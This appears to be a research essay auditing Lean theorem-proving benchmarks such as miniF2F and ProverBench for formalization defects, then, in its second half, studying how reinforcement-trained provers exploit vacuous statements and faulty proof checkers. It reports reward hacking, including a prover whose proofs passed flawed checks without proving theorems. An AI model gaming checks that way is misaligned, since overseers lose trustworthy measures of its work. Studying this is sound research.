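About 70% of the 4,833 findings are warnings about arithmetic or domains: 1,518 for possible division by zero, 796 for subtraction on ℕ, 540 for functions such as square roots and 538 for integer division. Two thirds of all the findings come from the full FormalMATH, which also supplies more than half of the statements.

Half of the 398 certified findings (199) are axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of 325 problems, rather than arithmetic errors. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite it instead of proving anything. The audit's example is the claim that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. The claim is true, because −a/(1 + a) equals −1 + 1/(1 + a). The only problem is that the file assumes it instead of proving it.

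Another 79 certified findings are counterexamples, and most of the remaining 120 are presumably vacuous statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues don't sort these findings by cause. A counterexample can result from truncation, a forgotten hypothesis or a mistake in the source problem. So at most 199 of the certified findings are arithmetic defects, and the number may be much smaller.

The totals also count some problems repeatedly. One statement can trigger several checkers, and the 13 versions overlap. FormalMATH-Lite repeats 425 problems from the full FormalMATH, and every problem in miniF2F's test set belongs to several of the seven miniF2F versions in the audit. If an unguarded n - 1 remains in all of them, it adds a finding for each version. The ratio of 4,833 findings to 10,318 statements, 47%, is therefore not the share of faulty statements in any benchmark.

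### Which miniF2F version descends from which

All the versions derive from OpenAI's 2022 Lean 3 release. Google DeepMind's version comes directly from it through mathport. According to *MiniF2F*, the maintainers removed false statements, strengthened weak ones, and added an English text to each problem so that readers could spot misformalizations more easily. They took these texts from a contest archive and an existing dataset of competition problems. The audit does not include this version.

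Kaiyu Yang maintains a separate Lean 4 port. The audit includes a snapshot from November 2023 and the current text, which has later corrections.

Harmonic corrected the statements more thoroughly and rearranged the validation and test sets. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) called Harmonic's version the most cleaned-up one and thought that Harmonic had privately proved every problem. Justin Asher replied with a copy that puts Harmonic's statements back into the original sets.

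Numina's copy covers only the test set. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the Kimina-Prover team reported repairing five unprovable statements, and Numina later corrected mathd_algebra_275. In May 2025 Rute still believed the copy had many false and vacuous statements. DeepSeek took Numina's text and changed three more statements.

Ospanov and colleagues released miniF2F-v2 in November 2025, in two editions. In the simplified edition, v2s, they corrected the English statements and made the Lean statements match. In the competition edition, v2c, they restored the original wording of the olympiad and American competition problems and no longer gave the answers. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) added MiniF2F-Hard, a version of the test set that also requires a prover to find the answers.

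These versions differ in more than small corrections, so two provers that solve a problem of the same name may have proved different theorems. In Numina's text, imo_1962_p2 assumes that √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, and the upper bound to prove is 1 − √31/8. Harmonic's text takes the square root of that difference first, which changes the bound to 1 − √127/32.

### Warnings in each version

| miniF2F version | Statements | Subtraction on ℕ | Integer division | Division by zero | All findings | Certified |
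|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2c (competition) | 488 | 28 | 20 | 45 | 193 | 8 |
| v2s (simplified) | 488 | 29 | 15 | 45 | 181 | 8 |
| Yang, current | 488 | 24 | 12 | 34 | 135 | 6 |
| Yang, November 2023 | 488 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 79 | 13 |
| Harmonic | 485 | 13 | 5 | 25 | 74 | 0 |
| Harmonic, re-split by Asher | 485 | 13 | 5 | 25 | 74 | 0 |
| Numina, test set only | 244 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 37 | 1 |

The checker gives between 2.5 and 6 subtraction warnings per hundred miniF2F statements, depending on the version. This rate is the best available upper bound on the share of statements with an unguarded subtraction that the checker can detect. The share in which truncation changes the theorem must be lower.

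A version with more warnings isn't necessarily worse. Between the two snapshots of Yang's port, certified findings fell from 13 to 6 and counterexamples from 5 to 0, while the total number of findings rose from 79 to 135. The two editions of miniF2F-v2 were checked by hand more closely than any other version, and they have the most warnings. Repairs can add warnings, as when Ospanov and colleagues deleted the three explicit guards from aime_1990_p4.

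A version with a clean row can still contain unfaithful translations. Harmonic's version has no certified findings, but its shortened mathd_algebra_15 is a misformalization with no subtraction or division for a checker to flag.

Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal proof for every problem in miniF2F-v2, yet the audit lists three certified counterexamples in each edition. Lean can't accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same statement in the same setting. The two groups may have used different versions of Lean or Mathlib, the statements may have changed in between, or one of the tools may have processed them incorrectly, but the counts alone don't show which.

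### Fifty-five warnings checked by hand

Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, of which 30 were about division by zero, 15 about subtraction and 10 about functions outside their domains. They judged 42 of the 55 (76%) to be real, meaning that no guard existed, and 13 to be false alarms. The high share of real warnings suggests the checkers are useful for deciding what to read first.

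This figure can't be read as an error rate, because a missing guard may have no effect on the theorem. Even if the 55 were a random sample, the share in ProverBench as a whole could be anywhere from about 64% to 86%. There is also no good reason to apply the figure to miniF2F, which has different problems and translators.

The published figures for ProverBench also disagree with one another:

| Type of warning in ProverBench | Main results | Results on filtering |
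|---|---|---|
| Subtraction on ℕ | 7 | 89 |
| Division by zero | 81 | 187 |
| Functions outside their domain | 19 | 151 |

The right-hand column adds up to 427, more than the 370 total findings in the main results. The hand-labelled sample contains 15 subtraction warnings, twice the maximum consistent with the main results. The larger figures may come from an earlier run in which the checkers proved fewer guards, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

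The labels are in some doubt. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to filter out false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3 let 17 through from a sample that supposedly had only 13. Its scores would fit a sample of 54 warnings, 37 of them (69%) real. GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed seven real warnings in the sample, yet the paper reports that filtering ProverBench with GPT-5.2 preserved every known real warning.

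The paper also has smaller errors: it gives the number of certified findings as 398 in most places and 399 in one, and it expands v2c and v2s as "complete" and "statement" when they stand for "competition" and "simplified". The main results do add up to their stated totals, and the contradictory warning counts concern only ProverBench, so I would trust the miniF2F rows more than the ProverBench row, though not as exact measurements.

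### Language models as judges of translations

A language model can compare a formal statement with the English problem, which a guard checker does not do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, checking each for six categories of error. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its error reports were correct. Both main models did poorly on wrong number types and domains, the category that includes truncation.

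Ospanov and colleagues found the opposite bias in a different setup. They used Herald, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, to translate the English problems, with up to 128 attempts per problem. An automated judge accepted 97.5% of its translations of the original test set, but human experts accepted 62.7%. This judge flags too few statements and the other flags too many, so neither gives a trustworthy count of faulty statements unless people check the results.

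### What miniF2F-v2 repaired

Ospanov and colleagues changed over 300 of the 488 formal statements, but many of these changes were not corrections of errors. Some made the Lean follow the English more closely, and others added the wrong options of a multiple-choice question. By their estimate, about 40% of the original formal statements contained an error. Their score tables divide the errors into these groups:

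| Fault in the original | Test set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 3 |
| Simplified | 40 | 48 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 |
| Total | 98 of 244 | 87 of 244 |

They attribute none of these to truncated subtraction, floor division or division by zero. The cube-root problem is one of the unprovable ones, but its exponent already had the right type.

Ospanov and colleagues list wrong types among the causes of simplification, giving the example of a goal proved for non-negative real numbers instead of all real numbers. They don't say how many simplified statements had a wrong type, so although they attribute no changes to arithmetic, we don't know how many were due to it.

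How many errors a reviewer finds also depends on what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues had two Lean experts independently annotate each problem in the miniF2F test set, and they report repairing about 15 errors. Ospanov and colleagues' groups add up to 98 for the same 244 problems. Part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues treat hiding the answer as a separate task, and they may also have started from a text with earlier corrections. An error rate for miniF2F is therefore meaningful only for a specified version and a specified standard of what counts as an error.

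### How often translators make truncation errors

FormalRx, a July 2026 system by Wang and colleagues for diagnosing translation errors, has a separate category for truncation. This category covers subtraction on ℕ, floor division, and functions that return something different on whole numbers. The FormalRx dataset contains 52,521 faulty statements in 28 categories.

Truncation is not among the ten most frequent categories. The tenth has 2,321 examples and the rarest category has 58, so truncation accounts for between 0.1% and 4.4% of all examples. Missing premises, the largest category, account for 13.8%.

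These percentages describe errors inserted deliberately, so they don't measure how often translators make the mistake. Wang and colleagues started with 17,825 statements they took to be correct and asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to insert errors. For each statement, the model produced one faulty version for every category of error that seemed applicable. The frequency of truncation therefore depends on how many of the original statements allowed that error. More than half of the original statements came from Mathlib, whose theorems are not competition problems, and they left out miniF2F because of its known misalignments.

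The starting material was not entirely clean either, since it included 5,505 statements from FormalMATH, where the audit has 141 certified findings. Wang and colleagues say their distribution reflects natural patterns of occurrence, but they seem closer to the truth in an appendix, where they concede that artificial errors idealize what happens in practice.

Ospanov and colleagues classified a small sample of natural errors, which translation models made on miniF2F's test set. A wrong or mismatched type accounted for 16.25% of Herald's errors, but this category doesn't appear in the breakdowns for the Kimina team's translator or OpenAI's o4-mini. The category is broader than truncation, but the comparison suggests that the frequency of type errors depends heavily on the translation model, so it may vary widely between benchmarks drafted by different models.

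### Why repairs can move a score either way

Suppose a benchmark has N statements. If repairing one of them changes a prover's chance of solving it from p to q, the expected score changes by (q − p)/N.

Repairing a false statement can't lower the score, because p is 0. Repairing a vacuous or weakened statement tends to lower it, because p is usually higher than q.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 statements, 20 of them false, and a prover solves 120 of the other 180, for a score of 60%. Deleting the false statements would raise the score to 66.7%. If someone corrects them instead and the prover solves three of the corrected statements, the score becomes 61.5%. The effect of a repair therefore depends on how hard the corrected problems are, and can't be calculated from the number of defects alone.

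The figure of three comes from an experiment by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. They took 20 statements with certified defects from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. The originals were all unprovable, so neither prover solved any. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The result confirms that provers fail on some problems they could solve if the statements were correct, but because the scores started at zero, the experiment couldn't have shown a drop. The sample is also too small to show how much scores on a whole benchmark would rise.

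Ammanamanchi and colleagues studied weakened statements by testing provers on both ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, and a corrected edition. The provers had lower pass rates on the corrected edition.

### Scores on the original miniF2F and miniF2F-v2

Ospanov and colleagues tested five provers on the original miniF2F and both new editions, with 32 attempts per problem. These are the results for the test set:

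| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every prover's score fell. Rute had suggested that correcting miniF2F might raise scores, guessing that false statements outnumbered vacuous ones. That guess may be right, but Ospanov and colleagues also restored the difficulty of many simplified statements, which had a larger effect. Scores fell further from v2s to v2c partly because provers also had to find the answer.

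When the repaired statements are scored by group, gains and losses cancel. The next table gives the change in problems solved from the original to v2s. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages above and rounded to whole problems.

| Prover | 13 unprovable | 40 simplified | 45 excessively simplified | Other 146 | All 244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | +4 | -6 | -11 | -9 | -22 |
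| Goedel-Prover-SFT | +4 | -6 | -20 | -2 | -24 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | +5 | -6 | -9 | -5 | -15 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | +5 | -7 | -10 | -1 | -13 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | +8 | -4 | -6 | -17 | -19 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B gained 5 problems from the repairs to unprovable statements and lost 17 from the repairs to simplified ones. Those groups account for nearly all of its net loss but very little of Goedel-Prover-V2's, where 17 of the 19 lost problems lie outside the three groups. Rewording elsewhere and chance differences between runs may both have contributed, but Ospanov and colleagues don't discuss this. A difference of a few problems between two versions is therefore weak evidence about any particular kind of defect.

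The scoring rule can determine whether correcting the benchmark raises or lowers a prover's score. In another experiment, Ospanov and colleagues started from the English problems, had the Kimina team's model translate them, and passed the translations to the provers. When they gave credit for every accepted proof, Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell from 77.5% on the original test set to 74.2% on v2s. Its score rose from 49.2% to 69.7% when they gave no credit for proving an excessively simplified version of the competition problem. The stricter rule lowered the score on the original test set because some of the English statements were themselves simplified, and correcting them removed most of that loss.

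### Isolating the arithmetic

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of truncated subtraction, floor division or division by zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose their 20 statements because a machine had certified the defects, whatever their cause. Ospanov and colleagues changed types, brackets, hypotheses, goals and the form of the answer, and they group the scores by how the changes affected difficulty.

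A direct test would use pairs of statements that differ in one operation. FormalMATH 5164 would be a suitable candidate, with the faulty subtraction in one copy and a cast to ℤ in the other. The same prover would attempt both copies with the same budget, over several runs, and a set of unaffected statements would show how much scores vary by chance. Enough pairs would give a separate estimate of how each type of arithmetic defect affects scores.

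Until someone does this, the certified counts give only rough limits. Each problem in miniF2F's test set counts for 0.41 percentage points of a score. Numina's copy has one certified finding, so repairing the affected statement can change a score by at most 0.41 points. In the full FormalMATH, the 141 certified findings affect at most 2.5% of the statements.

These limits leave out weakened statements, which have no counterexample or contradiction for a checker to find. If a translator stated the 1983 olympiad inequality over ℕ, where it is trivial, the subtraction checker would probably flag it, but the certified count would stay the same.

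## Judging whether a trained prover exploited a defect

A prover can get credit for a problem it hasn't solved if the formal statement is vacuous or weakened. People then say that the prover exploited the defect, which can mean that one accepted proof depends on the defect, that the prover often produces such proofs, or that reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more probable, made such proofs more likely. There is good evidence about a few individual proofs, but very little about how often provers produce them or how training affects this.

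One way to test whether a proof depends on a defect is to run it on the corrected statement. If it still compiles, it isn't an exploit. Failure doesn't prove that it is one, because changing a type can also break a legitimate proof. For example, a proof that uses the `omega` tactic can fail when the variables become real numbers, which `omega` doesn't support. For vacuous statements, a clearer test is to replace the conclusion with `False`. A proof that only derives a contradiction from the hypotheses will usually still compile.

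Measuring how often a prover exploits defects requires counting both the defective statements it attempted and the ones it proved through the defect. A list of striking examples gives only the second count. Measuring how training changed that frequency requires the same counts from a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts at each statement.

None of these claims requires the prover to recognise that a statement is wrong. A prover can find a contradiction by chance, and the kernel will still accept the proof.

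### What a pass-or-fail reward teaches

DeepSeek trained its prover with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, each training step used 256 problems and 32 attempted proofs of each. An attempt received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. In its usual form, GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at the same problem from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

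Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a vacuous statement and two succeed by deriving a contradiction. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes all six failed attempts less likely, even if one was a careful attempt at the intended mathematics.

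More generally, if a share p of the attempts succeeds, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. With 32 attempts, this gives:

| Successful attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 2 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 32 | 0 | (none) |

Training reinforces a successful proof most strongly when few attempts at the same statement succeed. If the checking software works, every attempt to prove a false statement fails, so the prover learns nothing from it. The prover can be rewarded for using a defect only when the defect makes the statement vacuous or weaker than intended.

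On a weakened statement, both an exploit and a proof of the intended result can succeed. If two of eight attempts use the defect and one proves the intended result, all three successes get the same reward and an advantage of about +1.29. The exploits get twice the total reinforcement because there are twice as many.

For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek kept problems that were challenging but that the model could already solve. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), which describes another prover trained with GRPO, reports keeping problems on which between 2 and 16 of 32 attempts succeeded. Rules like these remove false statements and vacuous ones whose contradiction nearly every attempt finds. They keep the vacuous statements whose contradiction the model finds occasionally, which are the ones where a success has a large advantage.

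DeepSeek's pipeline could also have created vacuous statements. Before reinforcement learning, the developers used expert iteration, in which proofs that Lean accepts become training data for the next version of the model. They got extra problems by splitting hard proofs into subgoals. In one of their two formats, each subgoal takes the earlier ones as hypotheses, so a false subgoal can make a later one vacuous even though the original theorem was sound. The prover's false lemma with the exponent `1 / m` would have this effect if it became a hypothesis of the next subgoal. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

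Testing may also have reduced the number of such statements. In the ProverBench thread, Rute recalled that the developers of the first DeepSeek-Prover had tested machine-translated statements for falsehood and contradictory hypotheses. The second version kept most of the earlier training procedure but added problems from other collections. If the same tests covered those problems, the prover had fewer defects to exploit during training, although such tests can miss contradictions and do not detect weakened statements.

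According to the DeepSeek paper, AlphaProof trains at test time on variations of the problem it is trying to solve. If the problem's formal statement has a defect, many of the variations probably share it, so training could repeatedly reward the same exploit.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on mathd_algebra_275

In May 2025, Thomas Zhu reported the best-known case of a trained prover using an arithmetic defect. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved mathd_algebra_275, whose hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5. Kimina-Prover had not solved it. According to Zhu, DeepSeek's proof used `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the current goal with `False`, so the rest of the proof has to derive a contradiction.

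Any proof of this statement has to use the contradiction, so this proof depends on the defect. Kimina-Prover's failure isn't evidence that it avoided the defect, because any attempt that didn't use the contradiction had to fail.

Zhu suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning. The reward calculation makes this plausible, but training didn't reward this proof of mathd_algebra_275, because the problem belongs to miniF2F's test set, which DeepSeek reserved for evaluation. If training was responsible, the model must have learned a general habit of exploiting errors from other defective statements and applied it here.

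Alternatively, the contradiction may be easy to hit by chance. Simplifying a numerical hypothesis is a routine step in Lean proofs, and here one such step completes the proof. DeepSeek's largest model made up to 8,192 attempts per problem for its best published score. If only one attempt in a thousand simplified the hypothesis in the right way, the chance of finding the proof would be about 3% in 32 attempts and 99.97% in 8,192. A prover that rarely takes this step could therefore still find the proof in a sample that large. Zhu didn't say how many attempts either prover had made.

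Two details slightly favour Zhu's suggestion. First, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a whole proof before Lean checks it, so the model chose `exfalso` without first seeing Lean reduce the hypothesis to a contradiction. Second, Kimina-Prover's failure is harder to explain if the move is routine. Kimina's best run in the DeepSeek paper's comparison also had 8,192 attempts per problem. If Zhu was referring to that run, Kimina's chance of finding the contradiction was probably below 0.04% per attempt.

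But Kimina's developers also used reinforcement learning, so the difference between the two provers can't be that only one was trained. They also differ in size, data and the way they write proofs. Kimina's best run left 47 of the 244 test problems unsolved, so its failure on one of them has many possible explanations.

The model's written reasoning would help show whether it recognized the defect or exploited it by chance. In the mode that achieved DeepSeek's best score, the largest model wrote an average of about 6,750 tokens (word fragments) per problem, most of them reasoning before the proof. If the model wrote in its reasoning for mathd_algebra_275 that 1/4 is 0 on natural numbers, that would suggest it recognized the defect. Zhu's messages don't include this reasoning.

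Without this proof, DeepSeek's score would fall only slightly, from 88.9% to 88.5% (216 of 244). The effect is more visible in the breakdown by subject, where the model solved all 70 algebra problems taken from the MATH dataset. This statement is one of the 70, so a prover that did not exploit the defect could have solved at most 69.

A high score is weak evidence of whether a prover tends to look for contradictions. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists a miniF2F score of 99.6%, or 243 of 244 problems, for ByteDance's Seed-Prover. If Seed-Prover's copy of the benchmark contained several vacuous statements, the system must have proved all but at most one of them, whether or not it had this tendency.

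ProverBench offers more opportunities to measure how often provers exploit defects, because some of the axioms in its files contradict one another or are false as written. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but the axiom asserts this equation for every linear function, including the one that is always 0. Eric Wieser derived 0 = 3 from it in one line. Rute thought that DeepSeek's model might have solved a number of these problems by using the contradictions. Someone could check the accepted proofs for this, but nobody in the thread gave a count.

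### A 2001 olympiad problem that truncation made vacuous

A clearer case for arithmetic is three years older. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, printed a proof that their prover had found for problem 6 of the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad. In current Lean, the miniF2F statement reads:

```
theorem imo_2001_p6 (a b c d : ℕ)
    (h₀ : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ 0 < d)
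    (h₁ : d < c) (h₂ : c < b) (h₃ : b < a)
    (h₄ : a * c + b * d = (b + d + a - c) * (b + d - a + c)) :
    ¬ Nat.Prime (a * b + c * d) := by
  sorry
```

The first subtraction gives the ordinary result because c is smaller than b. The second may not, because Lean computes b + d - a before adding c, and a can be larger than b + d. With a = 21, b = 18, c = 14 and d = 1, both sides of the equation are 312 in ordinary arithmetic. In Lean, 18 + 1 - 21 is 0 instead of -2, so the last factor is 14 instead of 12 and the right side is 364.

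Lample and colleagues noticed the truncation and wrote that it makes the exercise easier than it should be. In fact, it makes the statement vacuous. If a is at least b + d, the last factor is just c, and the right side exceeds the left by

(b + d + a − c)c − ac − bd = (b − c)(c − d),

which is positive because b > c > d. In the example it is 4 × 13 = 52, the difference between 364 and 312. If a is less than b + d, nothing truncates, and the right side exceeds the left by b² + bd + d² − (a² − ac + c²). This gap shrinks as a grows, but even at a = b + d it is still (b − c)(c − d). The two sides are therefore never equal, and no numbers satisfy `h₄`.

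The same calculation explains why truncation affects every solution. In ordinary arithmetic, the equation has solutions only when a > b + d, which is where Lean truncates.

The prover's proof depends on a truncated subtraction. Its final steps show that one side of `h₄` is strictly smaller than the other, which contradicts the hypothesis. It never finds a factor of ab + cd, as a solution to the olympiad problem would. Lample and colleagues, who built the prover, acknowledge this dependence and report that the proof is no longer valid on the corrected statement. Meta AI's announcement of the system, *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (2022), reports ten solved olympiad problems and doesn't mention the faulty statement.

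Training may also have made the proof more likely. The system searches for a proof one tactic at a time and trains on the proofs it finds. For Lean, the developers kept the proof of each statement that took the least computing time. When a weakened statement has both a quick proof that exploits the defect and a slower one that doesn't, this rule keeps the exploit for training.

However, the last step of the printed proof is `nlinarith`, an automated tactic that looks for contradictions among inequalities. A prover that regularly tries such tactics can show that `h₄` is impossible without having learned anything about truncation. Lample and colleagues compare models before and after this training. In one run, the share of test problems solved in 64 attempts rose from 35.3% to 41.0%. They don't make the comparison for this problem or separate exploits from other proofs.

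### Contradictions and weak statements outside arithmetic

Some accepted proofs depend on defects that have nothing to do with subtraction or division. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce one for imosl_2011_c6, a problem in an early version of the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by assuming that no natural number smaller than N is a period. This includes 0, which is always a period because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The hypothesis can therefore never hold, and the statement is vacuous.

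The printed proof applies the hypothesis to 0, shows that 0 is a period, and concludes from the contradiction. It looks more deliberate than a proof that simplifies whatever hypotheses are present, because it has to choose the one number that causes the contradiction. It also clearly depends on the defect, since a corrected hypothesis would cover only positive numbers and the proof's central step would fail. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the proof only as model-generated, without naming the prover or saying how it was trained, so the example can't support a claim about reinforcement learning.

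The same paper reports that Harmonic's prover Aristotle found a trivial proof of a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than what Erdős had intended, a flaw nobody had noticed before. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this exploiting the weaker formulation. The proof does succeed only because of the misformalization, but a weakened statement need not look wrong, and a prover is expected to prove an easy theorem when given one. The case is good evidence that provers can reveal translation errors, but it does little to show that they habitually look for them.

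Contradictory premises can produce accepted proofs even when nobody suspects that the prover learned to exploit them. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a conclusion follows from premises written in English. The system translates the premises into logic and changes its answer if a prover finds a proof. The researchers later used a separate solver to test whether the translated premises could all be true together. Of 378 changed answers, 69 (18%) rested on contradictory premises. The prover tried to prove the conclusion before its negation, so the system answered "true" whenever a contradiction made both provable. In 28 of the 69 cases, "true" happened to be correct.

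The study doesn't use Lean, and its errors are in English sentences rather than arithmetic, but the order of two search steps was enough to produce the pattern. In 13 of the 69 cases, the original premises were consistent and an intermediate result added by the system introduced the contradiction, much as a false subgoal could in DeepSeek's pipeline. The study also shows how to measure the pattern's frequency by checking the premises behind every accepted proof, including those that gave the right answer.

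### Comparisons before and after training

LongCat-Flash-Prover, from the Chinese company Meituan, provides the best direct comparison of checkpoints, although the defects were in the checking software. During reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs suddenly rose around step 80. The developers found that the model was producing proofs that passed the checks without establishing the theorem. They repaired the checks, restarted training from step 80, and compared the two runs on 1,024 training problems:

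| Proofs that passed | Faulty checks, step 100 | Repaired checks, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The original checks | 999 | 702 |
| The stricter checks as well | 286 | 499 |

For the model trained with the faulty checks, 71% of the apparently successful proofs failed the stricter checks, compared with 29% for the model trained with the repaired checks. Both models started from the same checkpoint and had a similar amount of further training, so the reward probably explains most of the difference. The exploits also displaced valid proofs, since the model with the higher apparent score produced fewer of them.

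Lample and colleagues saw something similar in a small environment for proving equations, separate from their work in Lean. Early versions checked some numerical claims approximately, and the model learned to use the rounding errors to prove any statement, including 2 = 3. Requiring exact arithmetic solved the problem.

In both examples, the theorem was formalized correctly, but the software accepted proofs that didn't establish it. Stricter checking can't help when the statement is misformalized, because the proof is valid. Training rewards a model in the same way for exploiting either kind of fault, but the model may find one kind much more easily than the other.

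*Sequent-Prover* (2026) includes a small comparison of how a trained model and its base model handle contradictory premises. The models solve logical reasoning problems using a solver that reports whether a set of claims can all be true. In one problem with 12 facts and 12 rules, the base model spent ten turns correcting errors in its code. The trained model found that the premises ruled out both the conclusion and its negation, tested the premises alone, and reported that they contradicted each other.

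Training can improve a model's ability to diagnose contradictions, at least in the two transcripts that the paper presents. The model reported the defect in these transcripts, but two selected transcripts don't establish a rate. Lean benchmarks usually give no credit for such a report. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that finds a contradiction earns 1 if it uses the contradiction to complete the proof and 0 if it points out the mistake instead.

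In their audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim too much when they write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence is a reporting bug in Lean, which is a fault in the checking software rather than in any formal statement. The bug let DeepSeek-Prover-V2 get credit for at least three unfinished proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses the same case as its Lean example of a model gaming its reward.

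LongCat-Flash-Prover and the equation environment support the claim that training can find loopholes and then strengthen their use very quickly, but not that it will find every loophole. If none of the 32 attempts uses a loophole, the reward can't reinforce it. The model must first find the exploit by chance or through some related skill, and a rare exploit may never appear.

The audit's experiment doesn't support "any" either. Neither prover got a proof accepted for any of the 20 unprovable statements, though a suitable fault in the checking software would have made that possible. This is weak evidence, because the models had already finished training and got no reward for finding such a fault.

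Kimina-Prover's failure on mathd_algebra_275 counts against a looser version of the claim, that a trained prover will use any defect it meets. It is not a counterexample to the strict version, because that statement was in the test set and so presumably brought no reward in training.

The drop in scores on the corrected edition of ProofNet doesn't show whether a prover exploited defects, because restoring a missing condition or a harder conclusion also makes a problem harder for a prover that doesn't exploit them. Someone has to examine the proofs to tell the two explanations apart.

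### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could also use the pairs of statements that would isolate the effect of arithmetic on scores to determine the role of training. They would test checkpoints of one prover from before and after training on these pairs. Some of the faulty statements should have an honest proof as well as an exploit, to show which one the prover tends to use when both are available. Only an exploit can succeed on mathd_algebra_275, so that statement measures only whether a prover can find the contradiction.

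Researchers could build suitable pairs by taking a problem that the prover sometimes solves and adding an irrelevant hypothesis about a natural number k:

```
Faulty:     (hk : 1 / 4 * k = 3)
Corrected:  (hk : (1 / 4 : ℝ) * k = 3)
```

The faulty hypothesis amounts to 0 = 3, while the corrected one holds when k is 12. A legitimate solution ignores k and should work with either hypothesis, but a proof that derives a contradiction from `hk` works only with the faulty one. The share of accepted proofs that fail on the corrected statement directly measures how often the prover exploits the defect.

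Other pairs should use defects that occur naturally. The 2001 olympiad problem could appear with its subtraction in ℕ and in ℤ, and the 1983 inequality could appear over ℕ and over ℝ. An unguarded denominator would cover division by zero. The set should also include contradictions of different depths, since a prover that habitually simplifies hypotheses would find the contradiction in `1 / 4 * k = 3` but not necessarily the impossible equation in imo_2001_p6. False statements would be useless here. The statements should be new so that the model has not already seen their proofs.

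The first checkpoint would be the model just before reinforcement learning. Researchers would then train it twice for the same number of steps, once on data that includes vacuous and weakened statements and once with those statements corrected. The second run is a control, because reinforcement learning also makes a prover better at ordinary proofs, including at finding contradictions where they are legitimate. If exploits increased equally in both runs, general skill would be the more likely explanation. A larger increase after training on the defective statements would support Zhu's suggestion.

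With invented numbers, the share of attempts that use the defect might change like this:

| Explanation | Before training | After training on corrected data | After training on defective data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Habit learned from defects | 5% | 7% | 25% |

Researchers should give every model the same number of attempts, length limit and sampling settings, and report the share of attempts that succeed. With 8,192 attempts, a prover that uses a defect once in a thousand attempts and one that uses it once in a hundred will both almost always succeed at least once, so reporting only whether any attempt succeeded would hide a tenfold increase. All models should also use the same repaired checking software, so that exploits of faults in Lean aren't counted as exploits of the statement.

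The researchers would then use Lean to recheck each accepted proof of a faulty statement against the corrected one. For the pairs with an irrelevant hypothesis, failure is strong evidence of an exploit because so little has changed. For pairs that change the type of several variables, the researchers would also need to check proofs of the corrected statement against the faulty one. If many of those fail too, then a type change alone often causes failure, so someone has to read the proofs.

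The number of statements matters more than the number of attempts, because attempts at the same statement tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a prover uses the defect at least once on 20% of the faulty statements before training and on 40% afterwards. With 20 faulty statements, the count rises from four to eight, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. With 100, the same percentage increase is about 3.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.
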